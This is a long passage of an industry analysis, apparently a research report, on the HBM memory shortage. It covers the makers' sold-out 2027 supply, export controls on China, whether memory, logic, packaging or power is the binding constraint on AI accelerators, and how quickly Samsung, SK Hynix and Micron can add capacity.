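SK Hynix had 14 customers under long-term agreements by October, and Samsung had 10, with another 10 in talks. SK Hynix's prices move with the market within a range agreed with each customer, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), and the company also takes deposits. Epoch AI cites reports that some customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML lithography machines to equip them.

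These agreements cover memory in general, including ordinary DRAM and, at Micron, flash storage, so they do not show how much HBM each customer will get. The makers still announce HBM volumes and prices one year at a time. But a customer that commits to five years of server memory and pays a deposit will presumably be better placed when the maker allocates its HBM. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* predicts that smaller companies, universities and governments will lose out because they are less able to afford the higher prices.

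### What the makers had sold by autumn 2026

All three makers reported results between the end of September and the end of October 2026, and each said that most or all of its 2027 HBM already had buyers.

| Maker | HBM for 2027 | All memory, 2027 and later | How long the shortage will last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, 28 October | Volume and price agreed with main customers | Long-term agreements cover over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028; "effectively sold out" through 2029 | Through 2030 |
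| Samsung, 29 October | Sold out | Aims for 60–70% under long-term agreements | Through 2028 |
| Micron, 30 September | Agreements for most of it | Over 75% of fiscal 2027 output committed | No end in sight |

Samsung's figures come from *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (The Business Times, 2026). SK Hynix's statement about its 2027 HBM comes from *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 사실상 완판"* (이, 2026). Micron's 75% comes from a Korea Herald report carried by The Tribune. Micron's fiscal 2027 began in September 2026, and most of its talks with customers are now about 2028. Micron also said that 2027 HBM prices are sharply higher, which narrows the profit margin gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to 鲍.

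SK Hynix's claim to be "sold out through 2029" counts demand it is still discussing with customers as well as the volume they have signed for, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The signed volume is a little over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix plans to keep it near that level so that it can use the rest to respond to the market.

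Its claim that HBM requests are more than twice what it can supply also needs some caution, because customers have a reason to ask for more than they need when a product is scarce, and to ask several suppliers at once. SK Hynix says the requests reflect actual purchasing plans, and that it checks customers' finances before it invests. The makers' investors want to hear that the boom will last, and Samsung's shares fell on the day of its results partly because its forecast was more cautious than SK Hynix's.

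The contracts and deposits are better evidence than the forecasts because customers have committed money. But customers may still want to renegotiate if demand for AI falls, and Micron's $32 billion of security covers only about a fifth of its $150 billion in contracted sales.

### The export controls on China

China was a major buyer of HBM until the end of 2024. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted HBM exports to China and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. The rule covers any stack with more than 2 GB a second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because their factories use American technology.

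Chinese companies bought as much as they could before the rule took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. If most were 16 GB stacks of the older HBM2E, they held about 0.11 exabytes in total and were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator uses four such stacks, so that month's shipments could supply about 1.75 million accelerators.

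The purchases also show up in Epoch AI's figures. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's HBM (38% in another Epoch AI description of the same data), worth $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four American designers. That share fell to 15% the next quarter. The remainder also includes unused stock, purchases by designers that Epoch AI does not track, and errors in the estimate, so it overstates what China bought. The Samsung shipments would account for half to two thirds of the remainder.

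HBM can still reach China inside a finished accelerator, which falls under separate rules, and the US has changed its mind on these more than once:

- In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips.
- AMD wrote off $800 million of its MI308X at about the same time, but reversed $360 million of this late in the year, after it got export licences and sold the chips.
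- The 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025 were waiting for approval to go to China. They hold nearly as much memory as the stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024, and much faster memory.

Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the controls had "effectively" closed the Chinese market for separate HBM stacks. Chinese firms can still buy ordinary memory. In October 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term contracts for server memory with Samsung and SK Hynix, some lasting until 2035.

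### What Chinese makers can produce

The leading Chinese maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has become the world's fourth-largest producer of DRAM. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than eight times what it was a year earlier, and it had 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter. A second factory in Beijing should raise CXMT's output to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's output today.

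Nearly all of this growth has come from ordinary DRAM for Chinese customers. There is much less evidence about CXMT's HBM. According to a ZDNet Korea headline from November 2025, CXMT planned to start mass production in 2026 with the reflow and moulded underfill method that SK Hynix uses. In the summer of 2026, Counterpoint was still unsure how much of the money from CXMT's stock-market listing would go into HBM. Counterpoint also expects CXMT's share of DRAM revenue to fall as the Korean makers ship more HBM4, which suggests that it does not expect CXMT to sell much HBM in the near future.

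If CXMT had a working HBM product and used a tenth of its planned 600,000 wafers a month to make it, it would produce roughly 0.5 exabytes a year, or 14% of this year's world output. This assumes 700 GB per wafer, as above for the leading makers. CXMT is new to stacking, and the leading makers lost many dies in their first years, so 0.25 exabytes is a more reasonable guess. That would be enough for nearly 4 million accelerators with 64 GB each, like the Ascend 910B.

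CXMT's harder problem may be getting the machines. CSIS notes that the company is subject to a US rule on exports to factories that make advanced chips. The Pentagon also lists it among companies with links to the Chinese military, though it briefly removed CXMT from the list in February 2026. Apple has been lobbying Washington to let it use CXMT's ordinary memory, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the American market to Chinese makers. If Apple succeeds, CXMT will have another well-paying use for its wafers and would give up more revenue by switching them to HBM.

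## Is HBM the scarcest part of AI computing?

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM, packaging to join the two, and a building with enough electricity to run it. Whichever is scarcest limits how much computing power the industry can add. HBM has probably been the scarcest since 2025, but advanced processor dies are nearly as scarce.

### Signs of a binding constraint

An input is binding if a little more of it would let the industry build more accelerators, while more of anything else would not. Nobody can run that experiment, so analysts look for indirect signs:

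- AI uses nearly all of the input. Chip designers can outbid phone makers for a shared input fairly quickly, but if AI already takes everything, they have to wait for new capacity.
- Its price rises faster than the prices of the other inputs.
- Buyers pay for its expansion, for instance with deposits or by buying the supplier's machines.
- Other finished parts pile up because it has not arrived, or designers change their products to use less of it.

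Any of these can mislead. Yearly contracts hide price rises for months, buyers may pay deposits to shut out competitors, and Nvidia's inventory of H200s at the end of 2025 was waiting for export approval.

### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American chip designers bought more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are the wafers for processor dies made on 3 to 5 nanometre processes.

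Like Epoch AI's HBM estimates, the comparison allows for the time it takes to build a chip. Factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so Epoch AI compares the chips shipped in 2025 with the roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Because supply was growing, using the wafers made in calendar 2025 would have made AI's share look too small.

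Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers bought nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then raised capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four designers' share fell to 80–85%. That is hard to reconcile with its figure of over 90% for the whole year, so it is unclear how much the bottleneck eased.

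HBM, by contrast, became the bottleneck in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The shares are weaker evidence of a shortage in the first half of that year than they appear. Export controls on China account for part of the jump in the four designers' share, and AI's share would be high even in a glut because almost nobody outside AI uses HBM. As late as October 2025, TrendForce (2025) wrote that buyers had healthy stocks of HBM3E, and it expected contract prices to fall in 2026.

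The signs are much clearer in 2026. Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases.

Nvidia is also considering less memory for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia had planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E until the middle of the year, then began evaluating eight-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4. TrendForce attributes this to memory makers having too few DRAM wafers to spare for HBM, and to uncertainty about how soon HBM4E will pass its tests and reach good yields.

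The investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August that Nvidia preferred eight-layer HBM4 so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At Rubin's 288 GB each, 15 million GPUs would need 4.3 exabytes of HBM, more than the industry's estimated output in 2026. With eight-layer HBM4, they would need 2.9 exabytes.

Using fewer HBM layers doesn't save processor dies or packaging, so a designer short of those would gain nothing by removing memory. The designer might instead be responding to scarce HBM or trying to cut costs. According to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026), TrendForce attributes the smaller configurations to limited HBM supply and rising system costs, and says weaker demand for computing is not the main reason.

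### What HBM and DDR5 cost

Makers quote memory prices per gigabit, so the table multiplies them by eight to give prices per gigabyte. The 2025 average for HBM and the 2026 price of ordinary DRAM are the estimates from the previous section. 장 (2026), in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*, reports the same HBM4 range as Sean. The prices for Samsung's HBM4 and for HBM3E come from The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), and the 2025 price of ordinary DRAM comes from S&P Global (2026).

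| Memory | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Kind of evidence for the latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | $2.90–3.20 | About $15 in the third quarter | – | Market average |
| HBM, average | About $16 | $13.40 | $29.60 | TrendForce forecast |
| HBM3E | – | About $12 | – | Press |
| HBM4 | – | $16.40 or more | $24–44 | TrendForce forecast |
| HBM4, SK Hynix | – | – | Nvidia $32, Broadcom $36, AMD $40 | Cantor, from trade-show conversations |
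| HBM4, Samsung | – | – | Upper $30s | Reported asking price |
| HBM4E | – | – | $40 or more | Asking price under discussion |

Judged by price increases, server DRAM was scarcer than HBM in 2026. Server DRAM contract prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would bring prices to about six times their mid-2025 level. HBM prices hardly moved over the same period.

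The main reason is that makers fix HBM prices a year ahead but reset ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. TrendForce calculates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that 64 GB DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026.

The price trend should reverse in 2027, with HBM rising faster than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise 122% on average. For ordinary DRAM it forecast quarterly rises of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5%, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together these amount to a rise of between 8% and 31% over the year. Price forecasts in this market have a poor record, though. In January 2026 analysts expected Samsung's ordinary DRAM to average about $6.30 a gigabyte for the year.

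Even after doubling to $29.60 a gigabyte, HBM would bring in only about two thirds as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM did at $15, assuming a trade ratio of three. SK Hynix's finance chief says the profit gap will narrow significantly in 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 협상 끝냈다…일반 D램과 수익성 격차 축소*.

TrendForce estimates that HBM used only about 23% of the three makers' DRAM wafers in 2026, as reported in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). In principle, AI buyers could outbid phone and PC makers for the rest, but the cloud companies that want HBM also want DDR5, and turning a DRAM wafer into HBM requires tools for making vias and stacking dies. The 2026 shortage was therefore of DRAM wafers in general, with HBM stacking lines as an additional limit.

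### Why a higher price is ambiguous

HBM's share of accelerator component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. If only the HBM cost estimate is wrong, HBM's share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. But HBM's share could have failed to rise only if the errors ran in opposite directions in the two periods, so the rise is probably real.

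But this rise came mostly from more memory per chip, so it doesn't show that HBM was getting scarcer. Nvidia's B300 carries about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on HBM grew 2.6 times from 2024 to 2025. If the price per gigabyte rose from $14 to $16, as assumed in the previous section, the higher price accounts for a factor of 1.14 and the larger number of gigabytes for a factor of 2.3.

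The change forecast for 2027 is in price. Some of the increase comes from a shift to a better product, since TrendForce expects HBM4 to grow from 31% of shipments in 2026 to 51% in 2027. At $16.40 for HBM4 and $12 for HBM3E, the 2026 mix averages $13.40, which is TrendForce's figure. At the same prices, the 2027 mix would average $14.20, only 7% more. So the forecast requires the price of the same products to roughly double.

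TrendForce estimates that eight-layer stacks also cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than taller ones. Each stack needs one base die regardless of height, so a shorter stack spreads the cost of that die over less memory.

What remains could be scarcity or market power. With only three makers, each earns more if the others expand slowly. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes supply as "more controlled than constrained" and says that the makers are deliberately limiting bit output. IDC publishes no evidence of idle lines, but a firm with market power can limit output by ordering fewer machines. The makers' record profits fit either explanation. To tell the two apart, the next section examines whether the makers are building as fast as equipment and construction allow. The distinction matters little to anyone trying to run models in 2027, because the same number of gigabytes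 will be available either way.

Memory's share of spending is an even less reliable sign of scarcity. TrendForce expects memory of all kinds to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50%. That would mean spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, falls by about 9%. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast that AI chip shipments will grow 54%, so the 68% is probably too high.

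### The case for 3-nanometre logic

Some people in the industry think that processor dies are now as scarce as memory. Epoch AI's 12% figure is for 2025, when most accelerators used older 4 and 5 nanometre-class processes. Rubin uses a 3 nanometre process, and competes for that capacity with phones, ordinary processors and other AI chips.

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips. Its 3-nanometre wafers brought in 25% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, when high-performance computing accounted for 68% of all sales and smartphones for 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). That category includes ordinary processors and networking chips, so AI's share is smaller than 68%, but AI chip designers have much less room to outbid phone makers than in 2025.

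C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in October that the gap between AI supply and demand was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). On the same call, he announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which will start volume production only in the first half of 2028. TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. *Why GPU and HBM Supply Is Still Broken in 2026*, by the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, relays a claim that demand for TSMC's advanced wafers is about three times supply. This is weak evidence, because the distributor treats the reports of a shortfall as commentary and benefits if customers order early.

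Logic looks less scarce than memory on the price test. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, slightly lower than in the second, while Micron's had reached 85%. But TSMC may charge less than its customers would pay because it wants to keep them for decades, in which case its prices would understate the shortage.

TSMC seems less worried about packaging. In autumn 2025 it was still trying to narrow the gap between CoWoS demand and supply. A year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), it promised customers enough CoWoS capacity. TrendForce expects capacity for this type of packaging to grow 83% by the end of 2027, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month. It expects Samsung and SK Hynix's combined capacity for making vias to grow only 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000.

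### The case for electricity

Electricity can limit AI computing even though AI uses a small part of the world's supply, because a data centre needs its power at one site and a new grid connection can take years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that he could end up with chips in storage that he could not plug in.

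This is the strongest kind of evidence, since it describes finished parts waiting for power. But one operator can be short of power while the industry is short of HBM. If Microsoft can't plug in its accelerators, another company with a powered building will buy the next batch, and the world total stays the same. Electricity limits the industry as a whole only when most large buyers are short of it. Nvidia's growing commitments and the sold-out HBM for 2027 suggest that they aren't yet.

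The rest of the evidence for power is mostly about 2028. Suppliers began to review their 2027 and 2028 plans in autumn 2026, partly because they feared that the American midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, according to TrendForce's analysis in 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！集邦：2028年轉跌 悲觀情境提前至2027年底* (2026). TrendForce also names power limits as a reason demand might change in 2028.

### When several inputs are short at once

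If the design of an accelerator is fixed, its inputs can't replace each other:

accelerators = the smallest number that the HBM, the packaging, the logic wafers or the electricity can support

Extra supply of any input except the scarcest does not increase output. However, designers can change how much of each input a GPU uses, and eight-layer stacks are the main example. With a third less memory in each GPU, the same number of DRAM dies is enough for 50% more GPUs, but making them requires 50% more of every other input.

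A rough calculation for 2027 shows how this shifts the shortage. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60%, which would take them from an estimated 3.7 exabytes in 2026 to about 5.7. Suppose all of that memory went into GPUs like Rubin, which have two processor dies each. Suppose also that a logic wafer yields 40 good dies, that a packaging wafer yields 15 packages (half the H200's 30, because each package holds two dies), and that each GPU draws two to three kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

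| | Twelve layers, 288 GB per GPU | Eight layers, 192 GB per GPU | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 20 million | 30 million | – |
| 3 nm wafers | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | About 1.7 million for all customers |
| Packaging wafers | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | About 2.5 million |
| Electricity | 40–60 GW | 60–90 GW | Not known |

The packaging supply is the average of TrendForce's figures for the beginning and end of the period. The 3-nanometre supply assumes that half of Epoch AI's 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers are 3-nanometre, and it leaves out any capacity TSMC has added since. The calculation also overstates demand for 3-nanometre wafers, because some of the HBM will go into older chip designs.

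With twelve-layer stacks, HBM runs out well before packaging or logic. With eight layers, AI would need most of the 3-nanometre supply, leaving less for phones and ordinary processors. Electricity demand is large in both cases, since 40 gigawatts is the output of about forty big nuclear reactors. Reducing the memory per GPU therefore turns a shortage of HBM alone into a shortage of HBM, logic and possibly power.

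A shortage of one input also lowers demand for the others. Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for flash storage because they could not get enough GPUs, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026). Export controls make China a special case, but the same mechanism applies elsewhere. If power shortages delayed data centres, HBM orders and prices would fall too. In that case, lower prices would not prove that HBM makers had caught up with demand.

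### The order of constraints by year

| Period | Scarcest input | Next | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | CoWoS packaging | HBM | Good: AI took nearly all of TSMC's output |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM | CoWoS packaging | Moderate: prices turned only in the autumn |
| 2026 | DRAM wafers and HBM | 3 nm logic | Good: price rises, commitments, less memory per GPU |
| 2027 | HBM | 3 nm logic, then power | Moderate: based on forecasts |
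| 2028 | Open | – | Weak |

Whether HBM is scarcer than logic in 2027 depends largely on how much memory designers put into each GPU. For 2028, the forecasts differ. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to start falling early that year, or at the end of 2027 if demand weakens sooner, which would free wafers for HBM. The research firm Omdia expects HBM to stay short until new factories are running in 2028 and 2029, with prices falling from 2030 (황, 2026, *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수*). Both forecasts could be right if memory makers have enough wafers but not yet enough stacking lines. If data-centre construction also slows, electricity could become the limit before the new memory factories are finished.

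## How quickly can the makers add HBM capacity?

A maker can get more HBM from its existing lines within months, but a new factory takes two to five years. The makers now have more cash than they can spend on construction, so the delay comes from getting buildings, machines and skilled people. Most of the factories now under construction will add little HBM before 2028.

### Five ways to make more HBM

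| Route | Time until more HBM comes out | Example or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better yield | 3 to 9 months | Samsung's HBM4 went from below 60% to about 80% in six months, according to press reports |
| Converting ordinary DRAM lines | About a year | Estimate: tool delivery plus one production cycle |
| Newer DRAM process | About 2 years | Micron's 1-gamma: first shipped in 2025, in HBM from 2027 |
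| Equipping an existing building | 1 to 2 years | Micron's Tongluo site: bought in March 2026, shipping in mid-2027 |
| New factory | 2 to 5 years | Micron's first Idaho factory: ground broken in 2022, first wafers in 2027 |

TrendForce estimated in 2024 that an HBM wafer takes more than two quarters to get from the start of the production line to a packaged stack. Reducing stacking failures raises output within weeks, but any change at the start of the line takes half a year to affect output.

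**Yield** is improving faster with newer generations, at least at Micron. Its 1-gamma process reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous process, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Micron also expects its twelve-layer HBM4 to reach mature yields much sooner than its twelve-layer HBM3E did.

**Converting a line** moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM. If makers moved another 5% of the world's DRAM wafers, about 85,000 of 1.7 million a month, they would gain about 0.7 exabytes of HBM a year at 700 GB per wafer, or 19% of estimated 2026 output. They would also lose about 2.1 exabytes of ordinary memory a year, some 5% of world output, and DDR5 now earns more per wafer than HBM. Makers can also convert flash storage lines to DRAM. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would do this at its Korean factories, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*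 (Burch, 2026), from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. This adds DRAM wafers but reduces the supply of flash, which is also scarce.

**A newer process** fits more bits on each wafer. Micron expected 1-gamma to make up most of its DRAM bits by the middle of 2026, less than a year after yields matured. But Micron won't use 1-gamma for HBM until HBM4E, in 2027. The next process, 1-delta, should enter mass production in the second half of 2027, starting in Boise, Idaho. Samsung is reportedly aiming for late 2027 with its equivalent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*.

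If each process adds 25% and a maker needs two years to move most of its production over, the gain is about 12% a year. That is roughly half the supply growth Micron expects, so the rest has to come from more wafers. A new process can also reduce the number of wafers a hall can produce, because it usually has more steps and so needs more machines. This is partly why Micron had fewer DRAM wafers in 2024 than in 2022.

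**Buying an existing building** saves construction time. In March 2026, Micron completed its purchase of a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip. The factory has about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, and Micron expects meaningful shipments from it in mid-2027, about 15 months after the deal closed.

### The main projects

Only a **new factory** can raise output for years on end. The table lists the main ones, along with the packaging plants that stack and test HBM. Micron's latest dates come from MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*, which reports an investor event on 1 December 2026. The date for Hiroshima's machines comes from Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026), and the details of Taichung and Taoyuan come from UDN's *美光台中 HBM 先進封裝二廠本月中啟用 桃園 EUV 新廠預計2028年上線*. The costs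 are the companies' own figures from when they announced each project, except Yongin's, which comes from Burch.

| Project | Cost | Building ready | First output | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SK Hynix** | | | | |
| M15X, Cheongju, Korea | Over 20 trillion won ($15 billion) | Autumn 2025 | 2026 | Company, October 2025 |
| First factory at Yongin, Korea | $500 billion for the whole site | February 2027 | After February 2027 | Burch, February 2026 |
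| P&T7 packaging, Cheongju | 19 trillion won ($14 billion) | End of 2027 | 2028 | Company, January 2026 |
| Packaging, Indiana, US | $3.9 billion | – | Second half of 2028 | Company, April 2024 |
| **Samsung** | | | | |
| P5, Pyeongtaek, Korea | – | – | 2028 | Company, November 2025 |
| **Micron** | | | | |
| Tongluo, Taiwan, existing building | $1.8 billion to buy | Already built | Mid-2027 | MarketBeat, December 2026 |
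| Idaho 1, US | Part of the $250 billion US plan | – | Mid-2027 | MarketBeat, December 2026 |
| Idaho 2, US | Part of the US plan | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | MarketBeat, December 2026, and Micron, June 2026 |
| First New York factory, US | Part of the US plan | – | About 2030 | Company, December 2025 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | – | Mid-2028 | Probably 2029 | MarketBeat and Evertiq, 2026 |
| Fab 11E, Taoyuan, Taiwan | – | 2028 | – | UDN, October 2026 |
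| HBM packaging, Singapore | $7 billion | – | First half of 2027 | Micron, June 2026 |
| Second packaging plant, Taichung, Taiwan | – | October 2026 | – | UDN, October 2026 |

The Korean makers' dates were mostly reported earlier than Micron's and may have changed. SK Hynix moved the planned completion of its Yongin cleanroom from May 2027 to February. According to *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM*, Samsung is also putting $34 billion into HBM production. That sum probably covers several sites.

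Micron's schedule has not slipped over the year. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (March 2026), Micron expected shipments from Tongluo in fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027. By June it had moved that date about a quarter earlier, and in December it confirmed mid-2027. The date for the first Idaho factory has stayed at mid-2027.

The date for the second Idaho factory is less clear. In June, Micron expected the first wafers in late 2028, but in December its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said the capacity would "come online" in mid-2028. Micron may have sped up the project, or Murphy may have meant that the cleanroom would be ready by then. The second explanation seems more likely because he also gave mid-2028 for Hiroshima, where Micron plans to start moving in machines only in the second half of that year. Installing and tuning them will take several months and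 production another two quarters, so finished memory from Hiroshima is unlikely before 2029.

The sites will not reach full output on these dates. Murphy said that each site will ramp gradually, meaning that Micron installs machines in batches and qualifies each batch before the next. Micron expects its total supply to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. On that forecast, two large sites that open in mid-2027 will maintain the growth rate through 2028 but not raise it.

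A big new factory that made 100,000 wafers a month, all for HBM at 700 GB each, would produce 0.84 exabytes a year, about 23% of 2026 output. If it used a quarter of its wafers for HBM, roughly the industry's share today, it would add 6%. A new factory can also add HBM indirectly by taking over DDR5 production from an older site, so that the maker can convert the older lines to HBM. The maker would need enough machines to make vias and stack dies.

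### Buildings

Chipmakers measure factory space in square feet of cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, steady temperature and a floor that hardly vibrates. In March, Micron listed cleanroom space and long construction times first among the limits on the industry's DRAM output. In June, it attributed the slow pace of new factories to long construction lead times everywhere, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complicated rules and permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure, but it gave no figures for any of these.

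Construction times vary among the makers' current projects. Micron broke ground at Hiroshima and Taoyuan in July 2026 and expects both buildings to be ready in 2028. SK Hynix broke ground at Yongin in February 2025 and plans to open the factory there in February 2027. Micron's first Idaho factory will have taken almost five years from groundbreaking to first wafers, though Micron began it just before a slump and had reasons to go slowly. Micron announced its New York site in October 2022 but broke ground only in January 2026. In a Micron press release of October 2026, New York's governor said that the project was months ahead of schedule.

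More than three years between announcement and groundbreaking is long compared with Asian sites, where the whole building takes about two. This affects future supply because Micron is shifting production towards the United States. It plans to spend more than $250 billion on American factories and technology by 2035 and wants to make 40% of its DRAM there, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026).

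Existing factories cannot always house new machines. The floors of Micron's existing factory at Taoyuan cannot carry the weight of the newest lithography machines, its ceilings are too low, and its maintenance areas are too small. Micron is therefore building Fab 11E, with floors designed for the generation after those machines.

Converting an old building is quicker than constructing a new one, but it is still slow. Micron began turning an old Taichung factory into its second HBM packaging plant in 2025 because its existing plant had run out of room. It planned to hand the building over to the production team in mid-October 2026. Donghui Lu, the chairman of Micron Taiwan, said the really hard work would start then, when the machines have to be moved in, installed and adjusted.

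### Machines, people and materials

Lu also said that the main limits in Taiwan are now delivery times for equipment, engineers and special materials, rather than cleanroom space. This is consistent with what Micron says about the industry as a whole, because in Taiwan it could buy one factory and convert another. Once a company has cleanroom space, equipment becomes the next limit. The same will presumably happen in Idaho in 2027 and in Hiroshima in 2028.

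HBM needs four types of machine that are hard to get quickly.

**EUV lithography** machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it sold about 50 in 2025. Memory makers compete for them with TSMC, which uses them to make AI processors. Micron adopted EUV later than its rivals, starting with its 1-gamma memory process. It will use more EUV in its next process, 1-delta, and has signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML.

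An EUV machine also saves space. Older machines need several exposures to print a very fine pattern, with etching and coating steps in between, and one EUV exposure can replace that sequence. Micron therefore expects the newest EUV machines to help it get more output from each cleanroom. A maker that couldn't get enough of them would need more of the older machines and more floor space to hold them.

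**Via etchers** make the holes for the vertical wires. Burch estimates that in February 2026 Samsung could produce about 680,000 DRAM wafers a month and SK Hynix about 620,000. TrendForce forecasts that the two will be able to make vias in a combined 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, about 42% of that February capacity. HBM used only about 23% of the three makers' wafers in 2026. If the forecast holds, via etchers should limit HBM output less over time, and the supply of DRAM wafers should limit it more.

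**Bonding machines** stack the dies. The 110 million stacks estimated for 2026 contain around 1.2 billion DRAM dies, so the industry has to place nearly 40 dies a second, day and night. The number of bonding machines a maker needs depends on the number of dies, not the number of stacks. If customers switch from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer ones, bonding the same number of dies takes almost as much work.

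**Testers** run a final test on each finished stack, so a maker that switched from twelve layers to eight would need up to 50% more capacity for that test. The switch would move some of the pressure from wafers to the back end of the line, where capacity is quicker to add.

Micron says it is working with equipment suppliers to get machines earlier, install them faster and upgrade old ones. It also has to compete for staff. Workers at Samsung and SK Hynix have won bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Micron's workers in Taiwan have threatened to strike for a larger share of the profits, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*.

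Materials suppliers have to expand too, and they want guarantees first. The Taiwanese company GlobalWafers runs the only American plant for blank 300-millimetre wafers, in Sherman, Texas, and its chief executive had publicly set conditions for enlarging it. Micron met them in July 2026 with $500 million and a ten-year supply contract, according to James (2026), *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*. The money comes from Micron's fund of up to $3 billion for American suppliers, which is also paying for the refining of critical minerals in New York State. Micron asks its own customers for similar guarantees, because a glut threatens memory makers as much as wafer suppliers.

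### How much the makers are spending

Micron spent $27.4 billion on factories and equipment in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in early September, up from $13.8 billion the year before. It plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Fiscal 2027 spending should therefore exceed $50 billion.

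The way Micron splits this money tells more about future supply than the total does.

| Micron's capital spending | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $27.4 billion | Over $50 billion |
| Share for construction | About a third | Approaching half |
| Construction | About $9 billion | About $25 billion |
| Equipment | About $18 billion | About $25 billion or more |

Construction spending almost triples, while equipment spending grows by perhaps 40%. In March, Micron expected construction spending to rise by only a little more than $10 billion. Most of the extra money is for cleanrooms planned for late 2028 or later, so it will not raise output in 2027.

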